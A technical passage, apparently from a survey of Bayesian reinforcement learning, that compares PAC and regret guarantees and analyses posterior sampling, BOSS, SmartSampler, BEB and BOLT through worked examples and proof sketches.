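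The two PAC definitions, by contrast, are compatible, because both tolerate a polynomial number of bad steps. The Bayes-optimal value is at most the posterior average of the true-model optima, so an agent's shortfall against it is at most the agent's expected shortfall against the true-model optimum, given what the agent has observed. If that expected shortfall exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the posterior probability that the current step is bad in the PAC-MDP sense is more than $\varepsilon/V_{\max}$. When the MDP is drawn from the prior, posterior probabilities are correct on average, so such steps can outnumber the truly bad ones only by a factor of about $V_{\max}/\varepsilon$. With a smaller $\delta$ to cover the runs on which the PAC-MDP bound fails, a planner such as R-MAX therefore also satisfies the PAC-BAMDP definition, with a larger polynomial. Its 738 exploratory tries are within the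 number of bad steps that the definition allows. The converse is false, since the Bayes-optimal agent satisfies the PAC-BAMDP definition but not the PAC-MDP one.

Regret is harder to combine with a PAC bound. A PAC bound doesn't count losses smaller than $\varepsilon$, so an algorithm can lose $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode forever and still satisfy it. Many PAC algorithms do something like this, since they stop learning once their policy is good enough. Regret is the total loss, regardless of how it is distributed, so an algorithm with excellent regret can still make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they become rare. Dann and colleagues show why the difference matters with the example of drug treatment, where a few severe complications and many mild side effects can add up to the same total.

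They also prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small $\varepsilon$ and expected regret that grows more slowly than $T$ on all problems with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose action 1 is slightly better than action 2. An algorithm with a finite PAC bound tries action 2 only a limited number of times. In another problem, where action 2 is slightly better, those tries have a positive probability of giving the same results. The algorithm then stops trying action 2 as before, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. To avoid this, an algorithm must keep trying both actions, and its tries of the worse one add up to infinitely many mistakes in the PAC count. The argument extends to Bayesian regret when the prior gives positive density to every pair of reward probabilities.

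This result does not apply to regret bounds that hold with high probability rather than on average, because they leave out the unlucky runs. An ordinary PAC bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ implies such a regret bound, but only at the rate $T^{2/3}$ and for one value of $T$, which depends on $\varepsilon$. The best achievable rate is $\sqrt T$. For a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

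Dann and colleagues propose a stronger criterion, uniform-PAC, that closes this gap. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes in which the policy is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum, in a task with episodes of length $H$. An algorithm is uniform-PAC if

$$\Pr\Big(\text{for some }\varepsilon>0:\; N_\varepsilon>F\big(S,A,H,\tfrac1\varepsilon,\ln\tfrac1\delta\big)\Big)\le\delta.$$

An ordinary PAC algorithm receives one $\varepsilon$ in advance and meets the bound for that value. A uniform-PAC algorithm must meet the bound for every $\varepsilon$ in the same run, so it can never stop learning. If its bound is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its policies converge to the true-model optimum and its regret grows as $\sqrt T$.

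Whether an algorithm qualifies again depends on the size of its bonus. A bonus proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, common in algorithms with low regret, keeps growing for any action the agent doesn't take, so the agent retries every action infinitely often. A bonus of order $1/\sqrt n$ eventually becomes too small to remain valid. Dann and colleagues use $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, which shrinks as fast as a bonus can while remaining valid at all times. With it, their algorithm UBEV has a uniform-PAC bound of order $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ for small $\varepsilon$, within a factor of $H$ of the best possible in their setting. Their definition covers only tasks that restart in episodes, and they left extending it to agents that never restart as an open problem.

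## What can planners that sample whole models guarantee?

A planner can avoid searching over hyper-states by drawing a complete transition model from its posterior and planning as if that model were true. It then needs only ordinary value iteration over the physical states, and it explores because the draw is random.

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the simplest planner of this kind, Bayesian dynamic programming. The agent draws one model from its posterior, solves it, follows the resulting policy for a whole trial, updates the posterior and draws again. Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, renamed the method posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) because it is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. In bandit problems, PSRL is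 the same as Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. Strens stated that the method always converges to the optimal policy but gave no proof, and Kolter and Ng wrote in 2009 that little was known about such algorithms in theory.

In the two-step example, the draw of $p$ exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.45, and the agent then takes the risky action at both steps. This earns 1.00 on average, because the draw contains no information about the true $p$. Otherwise the agent plays safe twice and earns 1.10. Its expected return is

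$$0.45\times 1.00+0.55\times 1.10=1.055,$$

which is less than the Bayes-optimal agent's 1.108 and even less than EXPLOIT's 1.10. Posterior sampling makes two mistakes here. It leaves the decision to explore to chance, and after a failed first try it takes the risk again, because it still plans with the value it drew.

### How long to keep a model

Drawing a new model at every step would correct the second mistake. The agent would then earn about 1.074 in the two-step example, because a failure would make a high draw less likely at the second step. But frequent redrawing is harmful in problems where exploration takes several coordinated steps.

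Suppose a prize lies at one end of a corridor, either ten steps to the left of the agent or ten steps to the right, with equal probability. An agent that samples one model and keeps it walks straight to one end and, if the prize is not there, knows it is at the other. An agent that samples a new model at every step moves left or right at random, since it learns nothing on the way, and takes 100 steps on average to reach either end. Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call this behaviour thrashing. But an agent that keeps a model for too long makes no use of what it has learned since it sampled that model.

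Strens therefore bases the interval between draws on the number of steps the agent is likely to need to plan ahead. When a task has trials, the agent draws a model at the start of each. In a maze where the agent might never return to the start, Strens also redrew every 24 steps. For a discounted problem, *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) suggests a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 steps at $\gamma=0.95$.

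In a task that never restarts, an agent that uses a fixed interval may never learn the best policy if the interval is too short for that policy's benefits to appear. Each change of policy can also lose some reward, so the regret may grow in proportion to time. Many optimistic algorithms avoid these problems by lengthening their intervals as they learn, for example by changing policy only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

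The same trick breaks the usual proof for posterior sampling, which relies on the drawn model and the true model having the same distribution. If the length of an interval depends on what happens during it, one kind of wrong draw can last longer than another. Osband and Van Roy give an example with one state, one action and a reward that is either always 0 or always 1, with equal prior probability. The agent redraws as soon as it receives a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps without one. A wrong draw therefore lasts one step if the true reward is 1, and 1,000 steps if it is 0. As a result, the draws overstate the total reward by about 250 on average, so the errors don't cancel as the proof requires. For this reason, Osband and Van Roy reclassified as a conjecture a regret theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári published in 2015.

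Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, avoid the problem by making the interval between draws random and independent of the data. Their agent draws a new model with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step and plans with discount factor $\gamma$, so the undiscounted reward a policy collects between two draws is, on average, its discounted value. Over $T$ steps, with $\gamma=1-\sqrt{SA/T}$, the agent's expected regret against the best long-run average reward is of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithms, where $\tau$ limits how far the best policy's expected total reward can stray from its long-run average times the number of steps. For five states, two actions and a million steps, the agent draws a new model about every 316 steps.

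This theorem also requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Osband and Van Roy describe a problem with two doors, one leading permanently to a reward of 1 per step and the other to no reward. If the agent has no information about which door is which, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $T/2$. Tasks that restart in episodes avoid this difficulty, because a mistake can lose at most one episode's reward.

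### A regret bound that holds for any prior

Osband and colleagues proved the first regret bound for posterior sampling in episodic tasks. For episodes of $H$ steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and $T$ real steps in total, the Bayesian regret is at most of order

$$HS\sqrt{AT\ln(SAT)}.$$

The bound holds for every prior, provided that nature draws the true MDP from it.

The proof starts from a simple symmetry. Before episode $k$, the agent's beliefs about the true MDP $M^*$ are, by definition, its posterior. The drawn model $M_k$ comes from the same distribution, so the two models have the same expected optimal value. Let $\pi_k$ be the best policy for $M_k$. Replacing the optimal value of $M^*$ with that of $M_k$ gives

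$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{M^*}-V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\big].$$

The left side is the regret, which involves the unknown optimal policy. The right side is the return the drawn model predicts for the agent's policy minus the return that policy earns, so it involves only the policy the agent follows. In the two-step example, the drawn model predicts 1.3025 on average, the same as the true-model optimum. The policy earns 1.055, so the regret is 0.2475.

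The agent can do worse than the drawn model predicts only if that model is wrong about the pairs the agent visits. The gap on the right side equals the expected sum, over the steps of the episode, of the drawn model's one-step prediction errors at those pairs. After $n$ observations of a pair, the true transition probabilities probably lie within a distance of order $\sqrt{S/n}$ of the observed frequencies. So do the drawn ones, because the drawn model is exactly as likely as the true model to fall outside any region computed from past data. Each visit therefore adds at most about $H\sqrt{S/n}$ to the gap. The sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over all visits is at most about $2\sqrt{SAT}$, which is reached when the agent visits all $SA$ pairs equally often. Multiplying by $H\sqrt S$ gives a total of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$.

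Optimistic planners use a similar argument but ensure that their estimate is above the true optimum in every episode. Posterior sampling needs the two values to agree only on average, so it needs no bonus. Osband and colleagues point out that a crude confidence region in the proof weakens the theorem but not the algorithm, which never uses the region.

### Reaching the best possible rate

The 2013 bound was too large by a factor of about $\sqrt{SH}$. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, reduced it to $H\sqrt{SAT}$, but only for priors that give each state-action pair its own independent Dirichlet distribution. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, closed the remaining gap by proving that unmodified posterior sampling achieves $\sqrt{HSAT}$, up to logarithms and smaller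 terms, under every prior, including priors that link different states and actions. No algorithm can beat this rate for the hardest priors.

The table gives the values of the three bounds for five states, two actions and 10,000 episodes of ten steps, without constants or logarithms. The agent could collect at most 100,000 in reward.

| Result | Priors covered | Leading term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
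| First bound, 2013 | Any | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | 22,400 |
| Dirichlet bound, 2016 | Independent Dirichlet | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 10,000 |
| Minimax bound, 2026 | Any | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | 3,200 |

The smaller terms of the 2026 bound add about 2,500 in this case. One of them, of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, is always smaller than the leading term, and the others hardly grow with $T$. If the transition probabilities may differ from step to step within an episode, the best possible rate is $H\sqrt{SAT}$, and Goo and Hong show that posterior sampling achieves that too.

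The factor of $\sqrt S$ in the older proof came from a dependence between the drawn transition probabilities $P_k$ and the drawn model's value function $V_k$. If a value function is fixed in advance, estimating its average over next states is like estimating any other mean, and the number of states does not matter. But $V_k$ comes from the same draw as $P_k$, so the 2013 proof had to allow for every possible value function at once. Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies $\hat p$ between the drawn and the true model:

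$$(P_k-P^*)V_k=(P_k-\hat p)V_k+(\hat p-P^*)V^*+(\hat p-P^*)(V_k-V^*).$$

The first two terms pair each model with its own value function, which the model determines, so they require no factor of $\sqrt S$. The last term does require it, but $V_k-V^*$ becomes small as the agent learns, and Goo and Hong bound its variance by the regret and the prediction errors. The factor then appears only in a term that grows logarithmically with time.

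The theorem assumes exact posterior sampling and exact planning, and it bounds regret averaged over the prior. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that posterior sampling may still learn slowly on some individual MDPs. If an MDP has prior probability $q$, its regret is at most the Bayesian regret divided by $q$, so an MDP with a prior probability of one in a thousand could have regret up to a thousand times the average. Under a continuous prior, every MDP has probability zero, so this argument gives no bound. Several variants add optimism to the draws to obtain worst-case bounds.

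*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) implements a version of posterior sampling with three language models. One writes a hypothesis about the environment consistent with the agent's current knowledge, a second acts for one episode as if the hypothesis were true, and a third then revises the written knowledge. All three were GPT-4o in the main experiments. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), the agent kept the original algorithm's efficient exploration in natural-language tasks such as Wordle. The regret theorems do not cover this agent because they require each hypothesis to be an exact draw from the posterior, and a language model's hypothesis is not guaranteed to be one.

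### What the regret bound leaves open

On the hardest priors, even the Bayes-optimal agent's regret grows at the minimax rate, so posterior sampling's regret is within logarithmic factors of the Bayes-optimal agent's. On other priors, posterior sampling can do much worse, because it only takes actions that are optimal in some model that is possible under the posterior.

Suppose we extend the two-step example to 100 steps and add a third action that gives no reward but moves the agent to a state that shows whether $p$ is above 0.55. An agent that takes this action first and then chooses correctly earns an average reward of 64.5. Posterior sampling never takes it, because in any fully specified model the action only wastes a step. With one draw for the whole episode, posterior sampling earns 52.75 on average. If the episode repeats with the same $p$, the agent eventually learns which action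 is better, but only by trying the risky one.

Posterior sampling also has no PAC bound on the number of bad episodes. Suppose the original two-step example repeats forever with a true $p$ of 0.4. While the agent plays safe, its posterior does not change, so each new episode has the same positive chance of a draw above 0.55. Eventually the agent draws such a value and takes the risk twice, losing 0.30. This happens infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The mistakes continue because posterior sampling never abandons an action that could still be best under its posterior, whereas the discounted Bayes-optimal agent of the previous section can abandon a good action forever after one failure.

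### Pricing information directly

A year before Strens's paper, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, had used sampled models differently, to estimate what an experiment is worth. Each model in the posterior implies an optimal value $q_{s,a}$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, so the posterior over models gives a distribution for $q_{s,a}$. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the actions with the highest and second-highest mean values. Learning that the true value of $q_{s,a}$ is $x$ helps only if it changes the agent's choice, which gives a gain of

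$$\text{Gain}_{s,a}(x)=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_2}]-x\big) & \text{if } a=a_1,\\ \max\big(0,\;x-\mathbb{E}[q_{s,a_1}]\big) & \text{if } a\ne a_1.\end{cases}$$

The value of perfect information, $\text{VPI}(s,a)$, is the average of this gain over the distribution of $q_{s,a}$. The agent takes the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[q_{s,a}]+\text{VPI}(s,a)$.

In the two-step example, the risky action has a mean value of 1.151 and a VPI of 0.160, for a total of 1.311. The safe action's total is 1.231. The agent therefore takes the risky action first, and the rule also selects the right second action after either outcome, so the agent earns the Bayes-optimal 1.108. But the rule assumes that a single try reveals an action's value completely, and it ignores whether any steps remain in which to use that knowledge. In a one-step problem, it still selects the risky action, by 0.601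 to 0.55, although the information is then worthless.

The rule can also undervalue information. Dearden and colleagues call it myopic because it considers learning about one action at a time. If two discoveries are useful only together, each can have a VPI of zero. The rule has no known PAC or regret bound. Its simplest form also requires a lot of computation, because it solves a batch of sampled MDPs before each action. Dearden and colleagues reduce the computation by reusing old samples with adjusted weights.

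### The best of several models

BOSS, short for Best of Sampled Set, aims for a limit on the number of bad steps. Asmuth and colleagues first presented it at a conference in 2009. The limit comes from the theorem of Strehl and colleagues, which requires optimism, accuracy and a bounded number of discoveries. A single draw is not reliably optimistic. In the two-step example, it falls below the true $p$ half the time. BOSS therefore draws several models and combines them:

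1. Draw $K$ models from the posterior.
2. Build a merged MDP with the original states and $KA$ actions in each. Action $(i,j)$ stands for the real action $j$ with the transition probabilities of model $i$.
3. Solve the merged MDP and follow its best policy, taking the real action $j$ whenever the policy selects $(i,j)$.
4. As soon as the agent has tried some state-action pair $B$ times, go back to step 1.

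BOSS's merged MDP is at least as optimistic as the best of the $K$ sampled models, because its policy can use one model in one state and another model in the next. Each state-action pair becomes known after $B$ tries and triggers only one new draw of models, so BOSS redraws at most $SA$ times after the start, or ten times on the Chain. Once every pair is known, the agent keeps its last policy forever, so any remaining error is permanent.

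The proof must first show that the merged model is optimistic. Lemma 3.1 covers a single state $s_0$ and a single draw of $K$ models. A model is optimistic if the optimal value it gives $s_0$ is at least as high as the true one. According to the lemma, a $K$ of order $\ln(1/\delta_1)/\delta_1$ is enough to keep the chance of drawing no optimistic model at or below $\delta_1$. Let $P$ be the posterior probability of drawing an optimistic model. If $P$ is at least $\delta_1/2$, the probability that none of the $K$ models is optimistic is at most $(1-\delta_1/2)^K$, which is at most $\delta_1/2$ for the stated $K$. If $P$ is smaller, the true optimal value of $s_0$ must be in the top $\delta_1/2$ of its posterior distribution. Since the true model is itself a draw from the posterior, this also has probability at most $\delta_1/2$.

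In the two-step example, the true $p$ and the $K$ sampled values are $K+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The best sample therefore falls short of the true $p$ with probability exactly $1/(K+1)$. By the same symmetry, this probability is at most $1/(K+1)$ for the value of any state in any MDP, so the logarithm in the lemma is unnecessary.

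Lemma 3.2 extends the result to all $S$ states and all $SA$ redraws by dividing the permitted failure probability among them, which gives a $K$ of order

$$\frac{S^2A}{\delta}\ln\frac{SA}{\delta}.$$

For five states, two actions and $\delta=0.1$, this is about 2,300 without the proof's constants and about 6,900 with them. The symmetry argument reduces it to 499. Asmuth and colleagues used $K=5$ in their experiments. At that value, a single state can lack an optimistic model with probability up to 1/6 at each draw.

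The second requirement is accuracy at known pairs. Asmuth and colleagues define a quantity $f(s,a,\varepsilon,\delta,\rho)$, the Bayesian concentration sample complexity. It is the smallest number of observations of $(s,a)$ after which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{m\sim\text{posterior}}\Big(\big\|P_m(\cdot|s,a)-P^*(\cdot|s,a)\big\|_1<\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\rho.$$

All but a fraction $\rho$ of the posterior then lies within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, so a draw from it does too, except with probability $\rho$. Over a whole run, BOSS redraws $K$ models up to $SA$ times, and each model covers $SA$ state-action pairs, so up to $S^2A^2K$ draws could be off by more than $\varepsilon$. Lemma 3.3 therefore sets $B=\max_{s,a} f\big(s,a,\varepsilon,\frac{\delta}{SA},\frac{\rho}{S^2A^2K}\big)$. With probability at least $1-\delta-\rho$, every sampled model is then within $\varepsilon$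 of the truth at every known pair throughout the run.

Theorem 3.1 combines the lemmas. It demands an accuracy of $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2$ in the transition probabilities, which keeps the error in the values to about $\varepsilon$, and it replaces $\rho$ with $\delta$. The number of visits to unknown pairs is at most $SAB$. With probability at least $1-4\delta$, BOSS is then within $4\varepsilon$ of the true-model optimum on all but

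$$O\left(\frac{SAB}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac1\delta\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

steps.

For an action with two equally likely outcomes, on a problem the size of the Chain with $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the sampled probability may be off by more than 0.005 only about four times in ten million. By a normal approximation, this requires a $B$ of about 560,000 observations per state-action pair. Asmuth and colleagues used $B=10$, so the theorem does not apply to the version of BOSS that they tested. For the version it does cover, its bound is above 500 million bad steps.

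The theorem resembles a PAC-MDP bound and uses the same benchmark, but Asmuth and colleagues assume that the true MDP is drawn from the agent's prior. The allowed failure probability can therefore cover every run in an environment that is very unlikely under the prior. Suppose the prior in the two-step example has counts (1, 99) and the true $p$ is 0.9. A draw of $p$ from this prior exceeds 0.55 with a probability of about $10^{-34}$, so BOSS would never try the risky action, even with thousands of samples.

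The analysis also assumes, for simplicity, that observations of one pair carry no information about any other, although the experiments include priors that link all the pairs. The analysis gives no general formula for $f$. Asmuth and colleagues state that $f$ is polynomial for an uninformative Dirichlet prior, which gives a guarantee similar to R-MAX's. For other priors, they can bound $f$ if the posterior concentrates on the truth fast enough.

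More samples make BOSS more reliable in the long run but worse in the two-step example. With $K=5$ and $B=10$, at least one of the five draws exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.95. When one does, BOSS takes the risk in both steps because it does not redraw between them. It earns 1.005 on average overall, less than posterior sampling earns with a single draw.

### Setting the number of samples from the variance

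Castro and Precup (2010), in *Smarter Sampling in Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the $K$ and $B$ of the BOSS theorem are hard to compute, so that users have to pick them by hand. Their SmartSampler, which later comparisons call SBOSS, chooses the number of samples separately for each pair:

$$K(s,a)=\max_{s'}\left\lceil\frac{\sigma^2_{s,a}(s')}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil,$$

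where $\sigma^2_{s,a}(s')$ is the posterior variance of the probability of moving to $s'$. The agent then merges the samples and acts as in BOSS. For an action with two outcomes, counts (1, 1) and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives nine samples. After 22 tries with evenly divided outcomes it gives one. A second version, SmarterSampler, also replaces the fixed $B$. It redraws when the posterior mean at the pair just tried has moved by more than a set number of standard deviations since the last draw.

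The average of $K$ draws has variance $\sigma^2/K$, and the formula picks enough draws to bring this down to $\varepsilon$. But the merged MDP uses the most favourable draw, and a small variance of the average does not make that draw optimistic. When $K(s,a)$ falls to one, the drawn value is below the true value about half the time, so Lemma 3.2 and the BOSS theorem no longer apply. The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, so any $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 or more gives one sample for every pair from the start. Castro and Precup report results with $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 and 0.5 on two of their mazes. By their formula, the agent in those runs was doing posterior sampling with a different rule for when to redraw.

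Castro and Precup prove no PAC or regret bound. Their main result uses Chebyshev's inequality to limit the distance between a sampled model and the posterior mean. For a pair with total count $\alpha_0$, mean probabilities $\mu_i$ and $N$ possible next states, the $L_1$ distance between the two is below $1/m$ with probability at least

$$1-\frac{(mN)^2}{\alpha_0+1}\Big(1-\sum_i\mu_i^2\Big).$$

This guarantee concerns two quantities that the agent computes from its own posterior, and it does not involve the true model. It is also vacuous until the agent has observed the state-action pair many times. For example, with five next states, mean probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two of them, and $m=10$, the expression is negative until the count reaches 800.

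Castro and Precup convert this distance into a difference in value with an inequality that they state without proof and that is false as written. It bounds the difference between two MDPs' values by $2\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest total variation distance between their transition probabilities, which is half the $L_1$ distance. For example, suppose that in one MDP the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step, while in a second MDP it leaves that state with probability 0.01 per step and receives no reward afterwards. At $\gamma=0.9$ the values are 10 and 9.17, a difference of 0.83, but the inequality allows only 0.18. Multiplying the bound by $1/(1-\gamma)$ corrects it. The algorithm does not use the inequality, so the error affects only the argument for its design.

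## What can planners that make the average model optimistic guarantee?

BOSS is optimistic because it draws many models and lets the agent pick the most favourable parts of each. Four other planners start from the average model, as EXPLOIT does, instead of drawing models. They make the average model more attractive wherever the agent has little data. BEB (Bayesian Exploration Bonus) and VBRB (variance-based reward bonus) add a bonus to the rewards, while BOLT (Bayesian Optimistic Local Transitions) and POT (Probably Optimistic Transition) alter the transition probabilities. Each planner then solves the altered model by value iteration, takes the best action and updates its posterior. The altered model is an ordinary MDP, so the planner never searches over hyper-states.

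### BEB: a bonus in place of learning

Kolter and Ng designed BEB for an agent that plans $H$ steps ahead without discounting and receives rewards between 0 and 1. Let $n_{s,a}$ be the sum of the counts for a state-action pair, including the prior counts, and let $\bar P$ be the average model. With $i$ steps left, BEB computes

$$\tilde V_i(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{1+n_{s,a}}+\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'|s,a)\,\tilde V_{i-1}(s')\Big].$$

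The counts stay fixed in this equation, so ordinary value iteration solves it. A Bayes-optimal agent would update its counts at every step and choose later actions accordingly, so the bonus must be at least as large as the extra reward that such updating could bring.

The size of that extra reward depends on how far one observation can move the mean probabilities. The limit of $2/(1+n)$ from the comparison with MBIE-EB follows directly from the update rule. Suppose a pair has counts $\alpha$ with total $n$, and the agent observes outcome $j$. The mean probability of $j$ rises by $(n-\alpha_j)/(n(n+1))$, and the other probabilities fall by the same amount between them. The absolute changes add up to

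$$\frac{2(n-\alpha_j)}{n(n+1)}\le\frac{2}{1+n}.$$

In the two-step example, a first success moves the mean of $p$ from 1/2 to 2/3. The total change is 1/3, and the limit is 2/3.

By the optimism lemma, BEB's value with $\beta=2H^2$ is never below the Bayes-optimal value. Within its $H$-step plan, a Bayes-optimal agent can add fewer than $H$ observations to any state-action pair, so the mean probabilities for that pair shift by less than $2H/(1+n)$ in total. Since the remaining reward is at most $H$, better information can raise the expected return from that pair by at most $2H^2/(1+n)$, which equals the bonus. Backward induction extends this to the whole plan.

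This argument gives a larger $\beta$ than necessary. With $i$ steps left, the agent has made at most $H-i$ observations and can collect at most $i$ in reward. A total shift of $d$ in the probabilities changes an average by at most $d/2$ times the range of the values. The bonus therefore only has to cover $i(H-i)/(1+n)$, so $\beta=H^2/4$ is enough, which is an eighth of the value in the lemma.

BEB also needs a rule for when to stop learning. Once the count for a pair passes $4H^3/\varepsilon$, the agent ignores further observations of it. With $\beta=2H^2$ and this rule, Kolter and Ng's theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

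$$V_H^{\text{alg}}(s_t,\phi_t)\ge V_H^*(s_t,\phi_t)-\varepsilon$$

on all but

$$O\left(\frac{SAH^6}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{SA}{\delta}\right)$$

steps. For five states, two actions, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the bonus constant is 200, each pair freezes after 4,000 observations, and the bound without constants or logarithms is ten million steps.

The proof adapts the three conditions of Strehl and colleagues (optimism, accuracy and a bounded number of discoveries) to the Bayes-optimal benchmark. A pair is known once its counts have frozen. At known pairs the bonus is at most $2H^2\cdot\varepsilon/(4H^3)=\varepsilon/(2H)$, so over $H$ steps it inflates the value by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Let $W$ be the event that the agent reaches an unknown pair within $H$ steps. Kolter and Ng cap the bonus at $H$, since no plan can earn more than that anyway, and $W$ then costs about $H^2$ at most. Together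 with optimism this gives

$$V_H^{\text{alg}}\;\ge\;\tilde V_H-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}-H^2\Pr(W)\;\ge\;V_H^*-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}-H^2\Pr(W).$$

If $\Pr(W)$ is at most $\varepsilon/(2H^2)$, the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the benchmark. Otherwise, the step has at least that probability of leading to an unknown pair. The agent can visit unknown pairs at most $4SAH^3/\varepsilon$ times, and up to $H$ consecutive bad steps can lead to the same visit. Multiplying $4SAH^3/\varepsilon$ by $H$ and by $2H^2/\varepsilon$ gives the $H^6$ in the bound.

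This decaying bonus is also why BEB is not PAC-MDP, as the example with the 3/4 payoff showed. Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions (Extended Version)*, report errors in the theorem's original proof. They discussed the errors with Kolter and Ng and consider them fixable. They do not list the errors, but they give a new proof for discounted problems, using a method they developed for BOLT.

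### BOLT: imagined transitions

The rewards in these problems are known, and only the transitions are uncertain. Araya-López and colleagues therefore found it more natural to be optimistic about the transitions. BOLT lets the agent choose an action $a$ together with a next state $\sigma$ that it would like to reach. It then plans as if it had already seen $\eta$ extra transitions from $s$ to $\sigma$ under $a$:

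$$\hat P\big(s'|s,(a,\sigma)\big)=\frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}+\eta\,\mathbb 1[s'=\sigma]}{n_{s,a}+\eta}.$$

The imagined transitions affect only the plan and leave the real counts unchanged. The altered MDP has the original states and $SA$ composite actions in each state, or ten for the Chain. Araya-López and colleagues estimate that each update takes $S$ times as long as in BEB. A flat Dirichlet prior avoids most of that extra time, because the best $\sigma$ for any action is then the next state with the highest $R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')$, which one extra pass over the next states finds.

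With $\eta=H$ and a flat Dirichlet prior, BOLT's value is never below the Bayes-optimal value for $H$ steps. The proof is again an induction from the last step backwards. At any point in its plan, a Bayes-optimal agent has added some $k<H$ observations to the counts of a state-action pair. Its mean probabilities are then a weighted average of the current ones and the frequencies in the new observations. The value is highest if all $k$ observations led to the best next state. BOLT assumes $H$ such observations, which puts more weight on that state and can only raise the value. Since $k$ is at most $H-1$, $\eta=H-1$ would also work.

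The lemma shows that BOLT is optimistic with certainty, whereas BOSS is optimistic only with high probability. BOLT is still not PAC-MDP. In a choice between two slot machines, $\eta$ imagined successes raise an estimate by at most $\eta/n$ after $n$ tries, and Kolter and Ng showed that no algorithm whose bonus shrinks this fast is PAC-MDP.

Optimism alone does not show that BOLT acts well. The agent's real return must also be close to BOLT's estimate, and the two differ in two ways. BOLT's transitions are not the average ones, and its counts do not change during the plan. Araya-López and colleagues connect the two with a mixed value function $V^{\text{mix}}$. It evaluates BOLT's current policy using exact Bayesian updating at known pairs and BOLT's optimistic transitions at all others. A pair is known once its total count reaches a threshold $m$. The proof then has four steps:

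1. The policy's real Bayesian value is the same as $V^{\text{mix}}$ unless the agent reaches an unknown pair, so it is lower by at most $\Pr(W)/(1-\gamma)$.
2. At a known pair, $\eta$ imagined transitions shift the probability of $\sigma$ by at most $\eta/m$, and no $H$-step value exceeds $H=\eta$. BOLT's estimate therefore exceeds $V^{\text{mix}}$ by at most $\eta^2/m$ per step, or $\eta^2/(m(1-\gamma))$ in total.
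3. BOLT's estimate is at least the Bayes-optimal value for $H$ steps.
4. Ignoring rewards after step $H$ costs at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$.

Putting these together gives

$$V^{A_t}(s_t,\phi_t)\;\ge\;V^*(s_t,\phi_t)-\frac{\Pr(W)}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\eta^2}{m(1-\gamma)}-\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma},$$

where $A_t$ is the policy BOLT computes at step $t$. Setting $m=4\eta^2/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ makes the third term $\varepsilon/4$, and a long enough $H$ makes the last term $\varepsilon/2$. The policy is then within $\varepsilon$ of Bayes-optimal whenever $\Pr(W)$ is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/4$. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this happens on all but

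$$\tilde O\left(\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

steps, where the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithms. The same method gives BEB a bound with $H^4$ in place of $H^2$.

### BEB and BOLT on the two-step example

With $H=2$, BOLT's lemma requires $\eta=2$. Two imagined successes change the risky action's counts from (1, 1) to (3, 1), so BOLT's estimate is 0.75 for each try and 1.5 for two. BEB's lemma requires $\beta=8$. The risky action has a total count of 2, so its bonus is $8/3$ and its apparent reward is 3.17 per step, or 6.33 over two steps. The Bayes-optimal value is 1.108, and no policy can earn more than 2. Even with the bonus capped at $H$, BEB's value is 5.0. BOLT's estimate stays at or below 2 even for a huge $\eta$, because a probability never exceeds 1.

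Both planners correctly take the risk first. If it fails, the counts become (1, 2). BOLT then estimates the success probability at $(1+2)/(3+2)=0.6$ and takes the risk again. BEB also takes it again. Each earns 1.00 on average, less than EXPLOIT, which never explores and earns 1.10.

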